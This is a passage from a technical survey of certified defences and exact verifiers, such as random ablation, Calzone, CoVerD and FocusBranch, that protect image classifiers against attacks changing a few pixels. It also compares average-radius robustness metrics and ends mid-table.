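Suppose the image has d pixels and the attacker changes ρ of them. A copy keeps k pixels, and there are C(d, k) equally likely choices, where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from d. The copy avoids all the changed pixels if its k pixels all come from the other d − ρ, which leaves C(d − ρ, k) choices. The chance that a copy includes at least one changed pixel is therefore

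Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k).

Copies that avoid the changed pixels are the same before and after the attack, so they get the same label. At worst, the attacker controls every other copy. The share of votes for any label can therefore move by at most Δ. If the winning label has a share p, it still has a majority after the attack whenever

p − Δ > 0.5.

For an ImageNet photograph with k = 2,000 and ρ = 16, a copy contains 4 percent of the pixels but has a 48 percent chance of including at least one of the 16 altered pixels. The winning label then needs about 98 percent of the votes. With k = 1,000, the chance falls to 28 percent, and 78 percent of the votes is enough.

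Keeping fewer pixels thus makes the vote harder to attack but gives the base classifier less to work with. There is also a ceiling. If Δ reaches one half, even a unanimous vote is not enough. When k is a small part of the image, this happens at approximately

ρ = 0.69 × d / k,

where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. For k = 1,000, no photograph can have a certificate for more than 34 pixels, however good the base classifier is.

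There are too many possible copies to count every vote, so Levine and Feizi estimate p from a sample. They use 1,000 copies to identify the winning label and another 10,000 to find a lower bound on its share that holds with 95 percent confidence. If all 10,000 copies agree, the bound is about 99.97 percent. Each certificate has up to a 5 percent chance of being wrong, so it is not a proof in the strict sense. They repeated the ImageNet certification with 100,000 copies and 99.9 percent confidence, and the median did not change.

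### Certificates on ImageNet

Levine and Feizi used ResNet-50 as the base classifier and tested 400 ImageNet photographs. In the table, the second and third columns follow from the formula for Δ, and the other columns are Levine and Feizi's results. In the median for all images, a misclassified image counts as worse than any certificate.

| Pixels kept (k) | Votes needed to certify 16 pixels | Largest possible certificate | Median, correctly classified images | Accuracy | Median, all images |
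|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 65% | 69 | 63 | 52.75% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 78% | 34 | 33 | 61.00% | 16 |
| 2,000 | 98% | 17 | 16 | 62.50% | 11 |

With k = 1,000, half of all the photographs have a certificate for changes to at least 16 pixels. Any change to a pixel's colour counts as one, so the attacker may choose all three of its colour values freely. The price is accuracy. An ordinary ResNet-50 labels 76.15 percent of ImageNet images correctly, about 15 percentage points more. (With only 400 photographs, the 61 percent has a margin of error of about 5 points.)

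For photographs that the classifier labels correctly, the typical certificate is close to the largest possible one. At k = 1,000, certifying 33 pixels requires more than 98 percent of the votes, and at least half of the correctly classified photographs reach that. The votes on these photographs are nearly unanimous even though each vote uses only one pixel in 50. A better network could raise the accuracy and the smaller certificates, but raising the median for already correct images by much would require a smaller k.

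The median certified radius for all images depends heavily on accuracy. At k = 500, the classifier labels only slightly more than half of the photographs correctly, so the overall median falls among the correctly classified photographs with the smallest radii and is 0. It certifies 63 pixels on a typical photograph that it classifies correctly.

### From medians to an average

*Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) makes a related criticism of medians, describing the median certified radius as a small slice of the curve that shows how many images have a certificate of each size. The average uses the whole curve. Levine and Feizi do not report the average, but their medians limit its possible values if misclassified images count as zero.

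At k = 1,000, at least 50 percent of the photographs have a certificate of 16 or more. At least 30.5 percent, half of the 61 percent that are correct, have one of 33 or more. By the tail-sum identity, the average certificate is at least

16 × 0.50 + 17 × 0.305 = 13.2 pixels.

For the upper limit, at most 61 percent of the photographs reach each size up to 16, fewer than 50 percent reach each size from 17 to 33, and at most 30.5 percent reach 34. This gives

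16 × 0.61 + 17 × 0.50 + 0.305 = 18.6 pixels.

The same calculation gives an average between about 16 and 33 pixels for k = 500, and between 7 and 10 for k = 2,000. The median ranks k = 500 last, with a value of 0, but the average ranks k = 2,000 last and may rank k = 500 first. Very large certificates raise the average for k = 500, although it misclassifies nearly half of the photographs.

These are averages of certificates, so they are lower bounds on the average safe radius of the voting classifier. The true value could be much higher, because the certificate assumes that the base classifier mislabels every copy that includes a changed pixel. The base classifier will often still label a copy correctly when only one of its 1,000 pixels has changed. On MNIST, Levine and Feizi found a median certificate of 8 pixels, while the attack they tried needed to change a median of 31.

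### Other smoothing methods

At about the same time, Lee and colleagues developed another L0 smoothing method, which replaces pixels with random values instead of marking them as missing, so the base classifier cannot tell which values are original and which are random. Levine and Feizi calculated from the published results that its median certificate on ImageNet is 1, counted in single colour values rather than whole pixels.

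Levine and Feizi estimate how much information is lost when missing values are replaced with random ones instead of being marked as missing. They set both methods to keep just under a tenth of the colour values, so that both need about 60 percent of the votes to certify one changed value. A copy with marked values then carries 116,168 bits of information about the original image, while a copy with random values carries only about 50,590. The calculation assumes that all possible images are equally likely, which is far from true of photographs, but it shows why marking the missing values helps.

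*Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2020) extends random ablation to classifiers that return several labels. It certifies that a label stays among the k labels with the most votes. On ImageNet, 69.2 percent of the test images were certified to keep the correct label in the top three when an attacker changes any five pixels. Converting certificates from an L2 smoothing method gave only 9.0 percent. This fits with L2 certificates covering few-pixel changes poorly, since covering arbitrary changes to five colour pixels takes an L2 radius of √15, or about 3.87.

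The 69.2 percent is not comparable with the results for a single label, because staying in the top three is easier. Suppose the correct label has 40 percent of the votes and the rest are spread so thinly that each other label has almost none. To push the correct label out of first place, the attacker must raise one other label to match it, which takes control of 20 percent of the copies. To push it out of the top three, the attacker must divide the captured votes among three labels that all match it, which takes 30 percent. With k = 1,000, the correct label is guaranteed to stay first when up to 11 pixels change, and to stay in the top three when up to 17 change. The simpler rule that requires a majority would give this image no certificate.

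Jia and colleagues also prove that for a single label, nobody can derive a larger radius from the vote shares alone, because for any larger change there is a base classifier with the same vote shares on the original image whose winning label loses or ties after the attack. Their radius can be slightly larger than Levine and Feizi's because they round each vote share to a value possible with a whole number of copies. On ImageNet the rounding makes no practical difference, since the number of possible copies at k = 1,000 has more than 2,000 digits. Larger certificates at the same k therefore require either clearer votes or information about how the base classifier reacts to changed pixels.

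*Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) still describes random ablation as the state of the art among certified L0 defences, but says its guarantees are too loose to be much use against patches. Δ is symmetric in k and ρ, so certifying the roughly 500 pixels in a patch covering 1 percent of a photograph would mean keeping at most 69 pixels. Methods designed for patches have far fewer possible attacks to rule out, but their guarantees depend on the patch's shape. Some rectangular patches reduce the certified accuracy of one such method to zero.

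*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up smoothing by replacing much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. This made certification nearly ten times as fast on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The method adds noise to the image rather than removing pixels, and its published comparison includes L1 radii of up to 3.0. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing one colour pixel can move three values by 1 each, so a radius of 3.0 covers arbitrary changes to only one pixel.

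### Two different classifiers

The estimate of 15 pixels for VGG-16 and the median of 16 for random ablation mean almost opposite things, though the numbers are similar. The VGG-16 figure is for one photograph and an existing network, and it is large mainly because DeepTRE found no small attack. The random ablation figure is a lower bound that holds with high confidence for half of 400 photographs, but only for the voting classifier.

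| | DeepTRE, one round | Random ablation, k = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | The original network | A vote over copies with missing pixels |
| Published ImageNet result | Bounds for one photograph | Certificates for 400 photographs |
| Largest possible lower bound | 1 pixel | 34 pixels |
| Status of the lower bound | Estimate | Holds with 95% confidence for each image |
| Evaluations to obtain it | About 200,000 | 11,000 |
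| Evaluations per prediction in use | 1 | 10,000 |

A certificate for the voting classifier does not apply to an ordinary ResNet-50. The base classifier has different weights and a different input format, and even if the two networks were identical, the vote could stay the same while the network's label for the complete image changed. Random ablation therefore provides no information about an existing network's robustness, but it provides a much stronger guarantee than DeepTRE could when the network can be replaced.

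Random ablation takes less time than DeepTRE to produce a certificate, but it makes predictions much more slowly than an ordinary network. At 1,000 evaluations per second, a certificate takes 11 seconds, while DeepTRE's first round takes more than three minutes. Each prediction takes 10 seconds instead of a thousandth of a second, which is too slow for uses such as driving unless the classifier uses far fewer copies or much faster hardware. Using fewer copies makes the estimated vote shares less certain, so the classifier has to abstain more often.

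The certificate also describes the vote over all possible copies, not just the 10,000 that the program draws. After an attack at the edge of the certified radius, the correct label might have only slightly more than half of all possible votes. The program could then abstain because its sample doesn't show a clear enough majority, even though the certificate is correct.

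## Exact verification against few-pixel changes: Calzone, CoVerD and FocusBranch

Random ablation gives guarantees for a specially built voting classifier. For an ordinary network already in use, the strongest guarantees against few-pixel changes come from exact verifiers. An exact verifier takes a network, an image and a number of pixels t. Given enough time, it either proves that no change to t pixels alters the label or finds a change that does. Calzone (2023), CoVerD (2024) and FocusBranch (2026) are exact verifiers built on the same basic idea.

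These tools avoid both gaps in DeepTRE's lower bound, because they analyse whole ranges of brightness and compare the original label's score with every other label's. But they have only handled networks with up to tens of thousands of neurons.

### One proof for many sets of pixels

Suppose a verifier proves that the label stays the same when 50 particular pixels take any values. This proof also covers every attack on five of those 50 pixels, because the other 45 can keep their original values. There are 2,118,760 ways to choose five pixels from 50, so one check replaces more than two million.

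To cover a whole image, the verifier needs a collection of such larger sets, called blocks, in which every set of t pixels lies inside at least one block. Mathematicians call this a covering design. A small example is the Fano plane, which has seven points and seven blocks of three:

{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {1,6,7}, {2,4,6}, {2,5,7}, {3,4,7}, {3,5,6}.

Every pair of points appears in exactly one block. If the points are the pixels of a seven-pixel image and an attacker may change two of them, checking seven blocks covers all 21 pairs the attacker could choose. Fewer than seven three-pixel blocks can't cover every pair, because each block contains only three pairs.

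The same division gives a minimum for larger images, and the table shows this minimum for a 784-pixel MNIST image when an attacker may change five pixels.

| Pixels in a block | Sets of five pixels in one block | Smallest possible number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 2.4 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 15,504 | 157 million |
| 50 | 2.1 million | 1.15 million |
| 100 | 75 million | 32,369 |
| 200 | 2.5 billion | 962 |

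Real coverings need more blocks than this, because their blocks overlap. Large blocks are also harder to verify. A network may withstand every five-pixel change and still fail when 200 pixels change at once, and in that case no verifier can prove the 200-pixel block safe. Much of the work on these tools has gone into choosing blocks large enough to save time but small enough for the proofs to succeed.

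### Calzone's loop

Calzone was the first of the three. Yuval Shapira, Eran Avneri and Dana Drachsler-Cohen presented it at SPLASH (2023), a conference on programming languages, under the title *Deep Learning Robustness Verification for Few-Pixel Attacks*. It works as follows:

1. Calzone covers the image with blocks of equal size.
2. For each block, a fast verifier called GPUPoly tries to prove that the label stays the same whatever values the block's pixels take. If it succeeds, Calzone is finished with that block.
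3. If GPUPoly fails, Calzone covers the block with smaller blocks, so that every set of t pixels in the old block lies in at least one new one. It then repeats step 2 for each of them.
4. If GPUPoly fails on a block of exactly t pixels, Calzone passes it to an exact solver.

If GPUPoly fails to verify a block, there may still be no attack that changes at most t pixels. The bounds from its linear relaxation may be too loose, or the only successful attacks on the block may change more than t pixels. Smaller blocks help with both problems because they allow fewer changes and narrow the range of values that each neuron can take, which makes the bounds tighter.

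The exact solver handles mixed-integer linear programs, which are systems of linear constraints where some variables must be whole numbers. A ReLU neuron fits this form because it is linear both when active and when inactive, and a 0-or-1 variable records which applies. The solver searches the possible combinations and either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists. This can take a very long time for a large network, but with only t free pixels, many neurons stay active or inactive throughout the block and need no such variable.

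The loop replaces each block that fails verification with smaller ones and sends the smallest to the exact solver, so it always reaches a definite answer if given enough time. If the solver finds an adversarial example, the loop can stop immediately because the network is not robust to the changes being checked.

Calzone plans the block sizes before it starts. It takes random blocks of each size and measures how often GPUPoly proves them safe and how long each check takes. It then works out which sequence of sizes has the lowest expected time. Suppose that t is 2, a seven-pixel block has failed, and each check takes one millisecond. Checking all 21 pairs directly takes 21 milliseconds. Calzone could instead use the seven blocks of the Fano plane and check the three pairs inside each block that fails. If a share p of the three-pixel blocks passes, the expected time in milliseconds is

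7 × (1 + 3 × (1 − p)).

This is 9.1 milliseconds if 90 percent of the three-pixel blocks pass, but 23.8 milliseconds if only 20 percent do. The intermediate step saves time only when more than a third of the blocks pass.

### Blocks of unequal size

Some of the most efficient coverings come from finite geometry, the field to which the Fano plane belongs. These coverings exist only for certain numbers of points, and an image rarely has exactly the right number of pixels. One solution is to take a covering with too many points, assign the pixels to some of them and delete the others. If we delete point 7 from the Fano plane, the blocks become

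{1,2,3}, {1,4,5}, {2,4,6}, {3,5,6}, {1,6}, {2,5}, {3,4}.

Every pair of the remaining six points still lies in a block, but the blocks now differ in size. A standard covering design requires blocks of equal size, and splitting the larger ones to achieve this would increase the number of blocks. Verification does not require equal sizes, so CoVerD, the tool that Shapira and colleagues built to improve on Calzone, uses the unequal blocks as they are.

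The sizes still affect the running time, because larger blocks fail more often. There are many possible starting geometries, and building the covering for each would take too much time and memory. CoVerD instead predicts the distribution of block sizes from formulas for its mean and variance. For example, if we keep 6 of 7 points, the average block keeps 6/7 of its three points, or about 2.57. From these predictions, CoVerD estimates the verification time for each candidate, then builds only the one with the lowest estimate. It generates the blocks as it needs them, which saves memory and lets several GPUs share the work.

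On average, CoVerD was 2.8 times faster than Calzone at t = 4 and 5.1 times faster at t = 5. It could still take hours on a difficult image, and its developers set a limit of five hours per image.

### Summing the t largest contributions

CoVerD's fast check still assumes that all pixels in a block can change, although the attacker can change only t of them. Suppose a block has 100 pixels and, for the original image, the linear bound on the margin between the original label and its nearest rival is 0.40. If each pixel can lower this bound by 0.01, changing all 100 lowers it to −0.60, and the check fails. But an attacker who can change only five pixels can lower it only to 0.35, which is still positive and so proves the block safe.

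Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen added this tighter bound to GPUPoly. It subtracts only the t largest contributions. On colour images, a pixel's contribution is the sum over its three colour values. The new bound takes about as long to compute as the old one.

On its own, this bound is often too weak for a whole image. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen tested it at t = 1 on the first 100 test images for several networks and compared it with Calzone's exact answers. Fashion-MNIST, in the last two rows, is a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. "PGD" marks networks whose training included attacked images.

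| Network | Correctly classified | Robust to every one-pixel change | Proven by the bound alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×200 PGD | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 36 |
| MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 94 | 93 | 57 |
| MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 99 | 94 | 43 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 83 | 75 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 86 | 83 | 0 |

On ConvBig, the bound proved nothing for any of the 94 robust images. The linear relaxation of such a network is loose when any of the 784 input pixels may change, even if only one does.

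The bound is much more useful inside CoVerD, whose blocks have at most 200 pixels. In tests on random blocks from three networks, it succeeded at least as often as the original check for every block size and every t up to 6. CoVerD can therefore start with larger blocks and needs fewer of them. On CoVerD's hardest robust images, the version with this bound was 1.24 to 7.07 times faster than the original, with a geometric mean of 3.16. It was slower only on some of the images that both versions finished within minutes.

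### FocusBranch's focus sets and levels

In Calzone and CoVerD, a block has to contain every pixel that the attacker changes. FocusBranch, which Deng and colleagues released as a preprint in 2026, removes this restriction. Each of its subproblems, or nodes, consists of a focus set of pixels and a number called the level. The node includes all attacks that change at most t pixels in total and at most

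t − level

pixels outside the focus set. If the attacker uses all t changes, the number inside the focus set must therefore be at least the level.

For example, suppose an image has eight pixels, an attacker can change four of them, and a node has focus set {1,3,7,8} and level 2. An attack on pixels 1, 3, 5 and 6 belongs to this node because only two of those pixels, 5 and 6, lie outside the focus set. The node excludes an attack on pixels 2, 4, 5 and 7 because three of those pixels lie outside the set.

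At level t, no changes are possible outside the focus set, so the nodes are the same as the blocks in the improved version of CoVerD. At lower levels, one proof can cover far more attacks. Suppose t is 5 and FocusBranch proves that a level 2 node with a focus set of two pixels is safe. This rules out every five-pixel attack that includes those two pixels, wherever the other three are. On an MNIST image, that is about 79 million sets of pixels.

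Such an image has only 306,936 pairs of pixels, compared with 2.4 trillion sets of five. If FocusBranch proves the node for every pair, it has solved the five-pixel problem.

### The bound for a node

To prove a node safe, FocusBranch computes the lowest value that a linear bound on the margin can reach under that node's attacks. It first takes the largest contributions from inside the focus set, as many as the level requires, and then the t − level largest contributions from all remaining pixels, inside or outside the focus set.

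Suppose the pixels in the eight-pixel example can lower the bound by these amounts:

| Pixel | In the focus set | Largest reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.03 |
| 2 | No | 0.09 |
| 3 | Yes | 0.01 |
| 4 | No | 0.08 |
| 5 | No | 0.06 |
| 6 | No | 0.05 |
| 7 | Yes | 0.02 |
| 8 | Yes | 0.01 |

Without the node's restriction, the worst attack uses pixels 2, 4, 5 and 6 and lowers the bound by 0.28. Attacks in the node can use at most two of these pixels. The worst attack in the node uses pixels 1 and 7 from the focus set, plus pixels 2 and 4, and lowers the bound by 0.22. If the bound starts at 0.25, the node is safe, although the bound for the whole L0 ball would fall below zero.

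This selection always gives the worst case. Any attack that uses all its changes must change at least two pixels in the focus set. Replacing two of them with the two strongest pixels in the set cannot weaken the attack, and the other two changes can then go anywhere. FocusBranch applies the same rule to the range of every neuron in the earlier layers. Tighter ranges there make the linear relaxation of the later layers more accurate.

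### Two ways to split a node

If the bound does not prove a node safe, FocusBranch splits the node into smaller ones. How it splits the node depends on whether the focus set has more pixels than the level requires.

When it does, FocusBranch covers the focus set with smaller sets and keeps the level the same. For example, the node with focus set {1,3,7,8} and level 2 can split into nodes with focus sets {1,3,7}, {1,3,8} and {3,7,8}. Because the level is 2, the smaller sets only have to cover every pair from the original focus set, and these three do.

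When the size of the focus set equals the level, FocusBranch adds one more pixel to the set and raises the level by one. In an eight-pixel image, a node with focus set {1,3} and level 2 splits into six nodes at level 3, one for each remaining pixel. If t is 5, a node with five focus pixels at level 5 cannot split further and goes to the exact solver.

FocusBranch can skip many of these new nodes. If it has already proven the pair {1,3} safe, it doesn't need to check {1,3,5}, because every attack that changes all three pixels also changes that pair. It only checks a set of three pixels if all three of its pairs have failed. If we draw each pixel as a point and each failed pair as a line between two points, these sets are the triangles. A hundred lines can form at most 400 triangles, so if 100 pairs fail on an MNIST image, FocusBranch needs to check at most 400 of the image's 80 million sets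 of three.

### Choosing where to start

FocusBranch can start at any level from 0 to t. A low level has fewer nodes, but each leaves the attacker more freedom and is harder to prove safe. The planner samples nodes of different sizes at each level, measures how often the bound proves them safe and how long this takes, and estimates the total time for each starting level. It then picks the level with the lowest estimate.

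On fully connected networks trained against few-pixel attacks, it usually starts below level t. On convolutional networks, it almost always starts at level t, so it does much the same as the improved version of CoVerD. This is because a neuron in an early convolutional layer depends on only a small window of the image. Even one pixel that the attacker can choose freely may fall on the most sensitive point in that window, and the verifier has to allow for this in each neuron separately. The resulting ranges are too wide for most proofs to succeed.

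Both ways of splitting help FocusBranch verify more images. On one fully connected network at five pixels, it verified 61 of 70 images using both, 56 when it could only divide focus sets, and 49 when it could only add pixels to them.

### Results on 13 networks

Deng and colleagues tested FocusBranch on 13 networks, with 100 images for most networks and a 30-minute limit for most checks. They first ran σ-zero, the attack that replaces the pixel count with a smooth function, and excluded misclassified images and those with a known attack within the given number of pixels. The candidates are the remaining combinations of network, image and number of pixels.

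| Pixels changed | Candidates | Verified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 954 | 952 | 99.8% |
| 4 | 849 | 839 | 98.8% |
| 5 | 740 | 641 | 86.6% |
| 6 | 646 | 367 | 56.8% |
| Total | 3,189 | 2,799 | 87.8% |

These shares measure how often FocusBranch could finish a proof where one might exist. They do not measure how robust the networks are, because the candidates exclude images with known attacks. Some of the 390 unverified candidates may have attacks that nobody has found.

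FocusBranch called the exact solver for only 206 of the 2,799 verified cases and proved the others with linear bounds alone. When given the whole problem, the exact solver verified only 1,245 cases on fully connected networks, compared with 1,599 for FocusBranch, and none on convolutional networks.

At five pixels, Deng and colleagues also ran both versions of CoVerD:

| Network type | Candidates | FocusBranch | CoVerD with the top-t bound | CoVerD |
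|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 421 | 367 | 179 | 1 |
| Convolutional | 319 | 274 | 196 | 99 |
| Total | 740 | 641 | 375 | 100 |

The time limit puts CoVerD at a disadvantage here, since its developers allowed it ten times as long. FocusBranch also checks many nodes together in one batch on each GPU, unlike CoVerD. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison on a single GPU without parallel processing, mostly at five and six pixels. On fully connected networks, FocusBranch verified 292 cases and CoVerD with the top-t bound verified 197. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch verified 140 and CoVerD 155. So the new nodes clearly help on fully connected networks, while the advantage on convolutional ones comes mainly from batching.

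Small differences between the tools' counts mean little. When the single-GPU test was repeated on one network, FocusBranch's count rose from 15 to 18 and CoVerD's fell from 18 to 12, probably because the measured times varied slightly and the planners chose different block sizes as a result.

Errors in a verifier's code can also make its proofs unreliable. Deng and colleagues left auto_LiRPA, a widely used verification library, out of the comparison because it reported some images as verified even though attacks on them were known. Its underlying method is sound, but its code for L0 assumes that all input values lie between 0 and 1, and some of the test networks rescale their inputs to a different range. Running a strong attack on verified images can catch such errors with little extra work.

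### Larger networks and colour images

Exact verification is still far from handling ImageNet. The two hardest networks are an MNIST network with 34,688 neurons and a CIFAR-10 network with 4,852. Against three-pixel changes, FocusBranch verified 8 of 9 candidates on the MNIST network and 4 of 5 on the CIFAR-10 network. Each MNIST candidate had a limit of one hour, and those FocusBranch finished took 13 minutes on average.

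Deng and colleagues tested only ten images on each of these networks and did not try more than three pixels. The CIFAR-10 network is difficult to verify because its images are in colour, so three pixels contain nine values that can all change. On both networks, the linear bounds are so loose that FocusBranch depends heavily on the exact solver.

### An interval for the average safe radius

None of these papers reports an average safe radius, but the counts for FocusBranch are enough to calculate bounds on one. The network afc1 has 512 neurons and classifies all 100 of its MNIST test images correctly. For each number of pixels k, the verified images have a safe radius of at least k, and images that are not candidates have a smaller one. The number of images with a safe radius of at least k is therefore between the verified count and the candidate count.

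At three pixels, FocusBranch verified all 90 candidates. Deng and colleagues give no counts for one and two pixels, but those 90 images must also be robust to changes of one or two pixels, so each count is between 90 and 100.

| Pixels changed (k) | Fewest images with radius at least k | Most images with radius at least k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 90 | 100 |
| 3 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | 70 | 72 |
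| 5 | 52 | 57 |
| 6 | 29 | 46 |
| Sum | 421 | 465 |

By the tail-sum identity, dividing these sums by 100 gives a mean safe radius between 4.21 and 4.65 pixels, with every radius above 6 counted as 6. Of the interval's 0.44 width, 0.20 comes from the missing counts at one and two pixels, which would be easy to obtain. Most of the rest comes from the 17 images still undecided at six pixels.

The lower figure also holds without the cap, since larger radii can only raise the average. The upper figure does not. Up to 46 images withstand every six-pixel change, and the published counts do not show how much further they go. If attacks showed that each of them fails after at most 20 changed pixels, their radii could be no larger than 19. The average without the cap would then be at most

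4.65 + 0.46 × 13 = 10.63 pixels.

The same calculation works for the four other networks that Deng and colleagues trained against few-pixel attacks. All four are fully connected. A misclassified image counts as zero.

| Network | Neurons | Mean safe radius, capped at six |
|---|---|---|
| afc1 | 512 | 4.21 to 4.65 |
| afc2 | 1,024 | 4.77 to 5.29 |
| afc3 | 1,536 | 4.69 to 5.16 |
| afc4 | 384 | 4.71 to 5.06 |
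| afc5 | 1,000 | 4.37 to 4.99 |

The intervals for afc2, afc3 and afc4 lie entirely above the one for afc1, so these three networks have a larger capped average than afc1 on the tested images. DeepTRE's published results contain no ranking supported by non-overlapping intervals. The difference might not hold for other digits, though, because with 100 images the sampling error for each average is about 0.3 pixels. The order could also change without the cap. The interval for afc5 overlaps all the others, so its rank is unclear.

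### Why 4.21 to 4.65 is not comparable with 2.1

DeepTRE's estimate of 2.1 pixels for the small MNIST network sDNN is less than half of afc1's lower bound, but this does not show that afc1 is twice as robust, because sDNN classifies shrunken digits. Measured as a share of the image, sDNN would be the more robust network, since 2.1 pixels is about 1.1 percent of its image, while afc1's 4.21 to 4.65 pixels is only about 0.5 to 0.6 percent of a full-size one.

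Deng and colleagues also trained afc1 specifically to resist few-pixel attacks, which tends to make a network easier to verify. Ruan and colleagues describe no such training for sDNN.

The two figures also measure slightly different things. The interval for afc1 contains the mean safe radius capped at six, and every image counted towards its lower end has a proof. The 2.1 is an uncapped midpoint that relies on unproven lower bounds. Because of the offset of one, the corresponding average safe radius could be closer to 1.1 or 1.6.

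A fair comparison would run both tools on the same network and images. sDNN would suit this, because its images have only 196 pixels and most of its radii seem to be small. An exact verifier might determine most of these radii by t = 3, which would show the true average and how often DeepTRE's lower bounds were wrong.

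## Average radii under L2 and L-infinity, and beyond the test set

Researchers averaged the distance to the nearest adversarial example under L2 and L-infinity several years before DeepTRE did so for pixel counts. Later work on L2 and L-infinity also examined two problems that matter for pixel counts. A mean can hide how a network performs on its hardest images, and a test set may differ from the images the network will process in use.

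### Averages before DeepTRE

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, defined robustness as the average L2 length of the smallest change that flips a classifier's label. They studied classifiers with two labels. They ignored whether the original label was correct, as Ruan and colleagues later did for pixel-count distance. An earlier definition averaged the sizes of the smallest changes that make the classifier wrong, so misclassified images counted as zero.

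One of their examples shows why accuracy cannot replace such a measure. Each image contains a single line, and the classifier has to decide whether it is vertical or horizontal. The vertical images are also brighter by a small amount a at every pixel, and the horizontal ones darker by the same amount. A linear classifier that simply adds up the brightness gets every image right, but for images with d pixels its average robustness is only

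√d × a.

With 25 pixels and a = 0.02, this is 0.1. Darkening every pixel of a vertical image by just over 0.02 flips the label, though anyone can still see which way the line runs. Darkening one pixel of the line by just over 0.5 also flips it, so the nearest adversarial example is one pixel away.

Wang and colleagues list a version of the average that divides the L2 length of each change by the L2 length of the image. A change of length 1 then counts as 0.1 on an image of length 10 and as 0.05 on an image of length 20, so bright images appear less robust than dark ones that need a change of the same length.

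These definitions require the smallest change, which is hard to find. In *Lower bounds on the robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2017), Peck and colleagues derived lower bounds on it by working layer by layer through the network. The average of such bounds is a lower bound on the average distance, but it may be far too low. A reviewer of the paper objected that the smallest changes found by a simple gradient attack were several orders of magnitude larger than the bounds. The reviewer added that the attack might explain part of this gap, since it could have missed much smaller changes.

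### How often and how closely adversarial examples occur

Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, replaced the single average with two numbers. Let ρ be an image's L-infinity distance to the nearest adversarial example and ε a threshold beyond which attacks no longer matter. Then

frequency = share of images with ρ ≤ ε,

severity = average ρ among those images.

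The second name is confusing because a smaller number means a more severe problem. Their threshold was 20 brightness steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

To estimate ρ, they used the fact that a ReLU network is linear within small regions of the input space. Their algorithm solves a linear program to find the nearest image with a different label in the region that contains the original. It considers only the label with the second-highest score. The nearest adversarial example may lie in another region or have a third label, so the algorithm can overestimate ρ and therefore underestimate the frequency.

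Even so, the new algorithm found far more adversarial examples than the older attack. On LeNet, an MNIST network with 99.08 percent accuracy, the measured frequency was 7.15 percent, against 1.32 percent with the older attack. They then trained LeNet further on adversarial examples from the older attack. The frequency fell from 1.32 to 0.99 percent when they measured it with that attack, but only from 7.15 to 6.97 percent with the new algorithm, so the extra training had mostly made the network more resistant to the older attack alone.

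Severity can be misleading on its own, because the set of images it covers changes from network to network. If training protects the images that were only just within the threshold, the remaining ones are closer to an adversarial example on average, and the severity looks worse. Combining the two numbers solves this. An image outside the threshold has a distance of more than ε, so if we count all such distances as exactly ε, the mean is

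frequency × severity + (1 − frequency) × ε.

This is the L-infinity version of the capped average that FocusBranch's results gave for pixel counts. The last column of the table below shows this average, calculated from Bastani and colleagues' figures. NiN is a CIFAR-10 network, and the retrained networks were trained on adversarial examples that the new algorithm found.

| Network | Frequency | Severity | Mean distance, capped at 20 |
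|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 7.15% | 12.4 | 19.5 |
| LeNet, retrained | 5.03% | 11.7 | 19.6 |
| NiN | 61.5% | 2.82 | 9.4 |
| NiN, retrained | 59.6% | 3.88 | 10.4 |

Retraining slightly worsened LeNet's severity but raised its capped mean. It improved both measures for NiN, but most images still have an adversarial example within the threshold.

### The average certified radius

The best-known average under L2 comes from randomised smoothing. The classifier takes a vote over copies of the image with random noise on every pixel, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has a share p of the votes over all possible copies, and p is more than one half, no change shorter than

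R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the outcome. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area to its left. It is 0 for p = 0.5, about 1 for p = 0.84 and about 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5, a label with 84 percent of the votes therefore has a certified radius of 0.5.

The average certified radius is the mean of R over the test set, counting each misclassified image as zero. It equals the area under the curve that shows, for each radius r, the share of images classified correctly with a certified radius of at least r.

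The average depends strongly on σ, which the developer chooses. *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) found that the average rises with σ up to somewhere between 0.5 and 1.0 and then falls, because too much noise destroys the differences between the classes. With better training, the fall can start at a higher σ. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) gives CIFAR-10 results for a training method called CAT-RS. Its average rises from 0.562 at σ = 0.25 to 0.757 at 0.5 and 0.815 at 1.0. Over the same range, its accuracy falls from 76.3 to 43.2 percent, so the classifier with the highest of these averages is wrong on most of the test set.

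### How a few easy images can dominate

Sun and colleagues want researchers to stop using the average certified radius to evaluate randomised smoothing. They reviewed 13 smoothing methods from major conferences between 2020 and 2024, ten of which came with a customised model and a claim to be the best available. For seven of the ten, this claim was based on the average alone, without an improvement at every radius.

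Their first argument is about a classifier that always gives the same answer. That answer gets every vote, so p = 1, and Φ⁻¹(1) is infinite. The classifier's average radius is therefore infinite as long as at least one test image has that label. In practice, a program draws a limited number of copies and can prove only that p is very close to 1, which keeps the radius finite. With the usual 100,000 copies and 99.9 percent confidence, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ.

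The number of copies can then decide which classifier looks better. Sun and colleagues compare the constant classifier with one that gets 90 percent of the votes right on every image, for two equally common labels and σ = 1:

| Noisy copies | Constant classifier | 90 percent of votes on every image |
|---|---|---|
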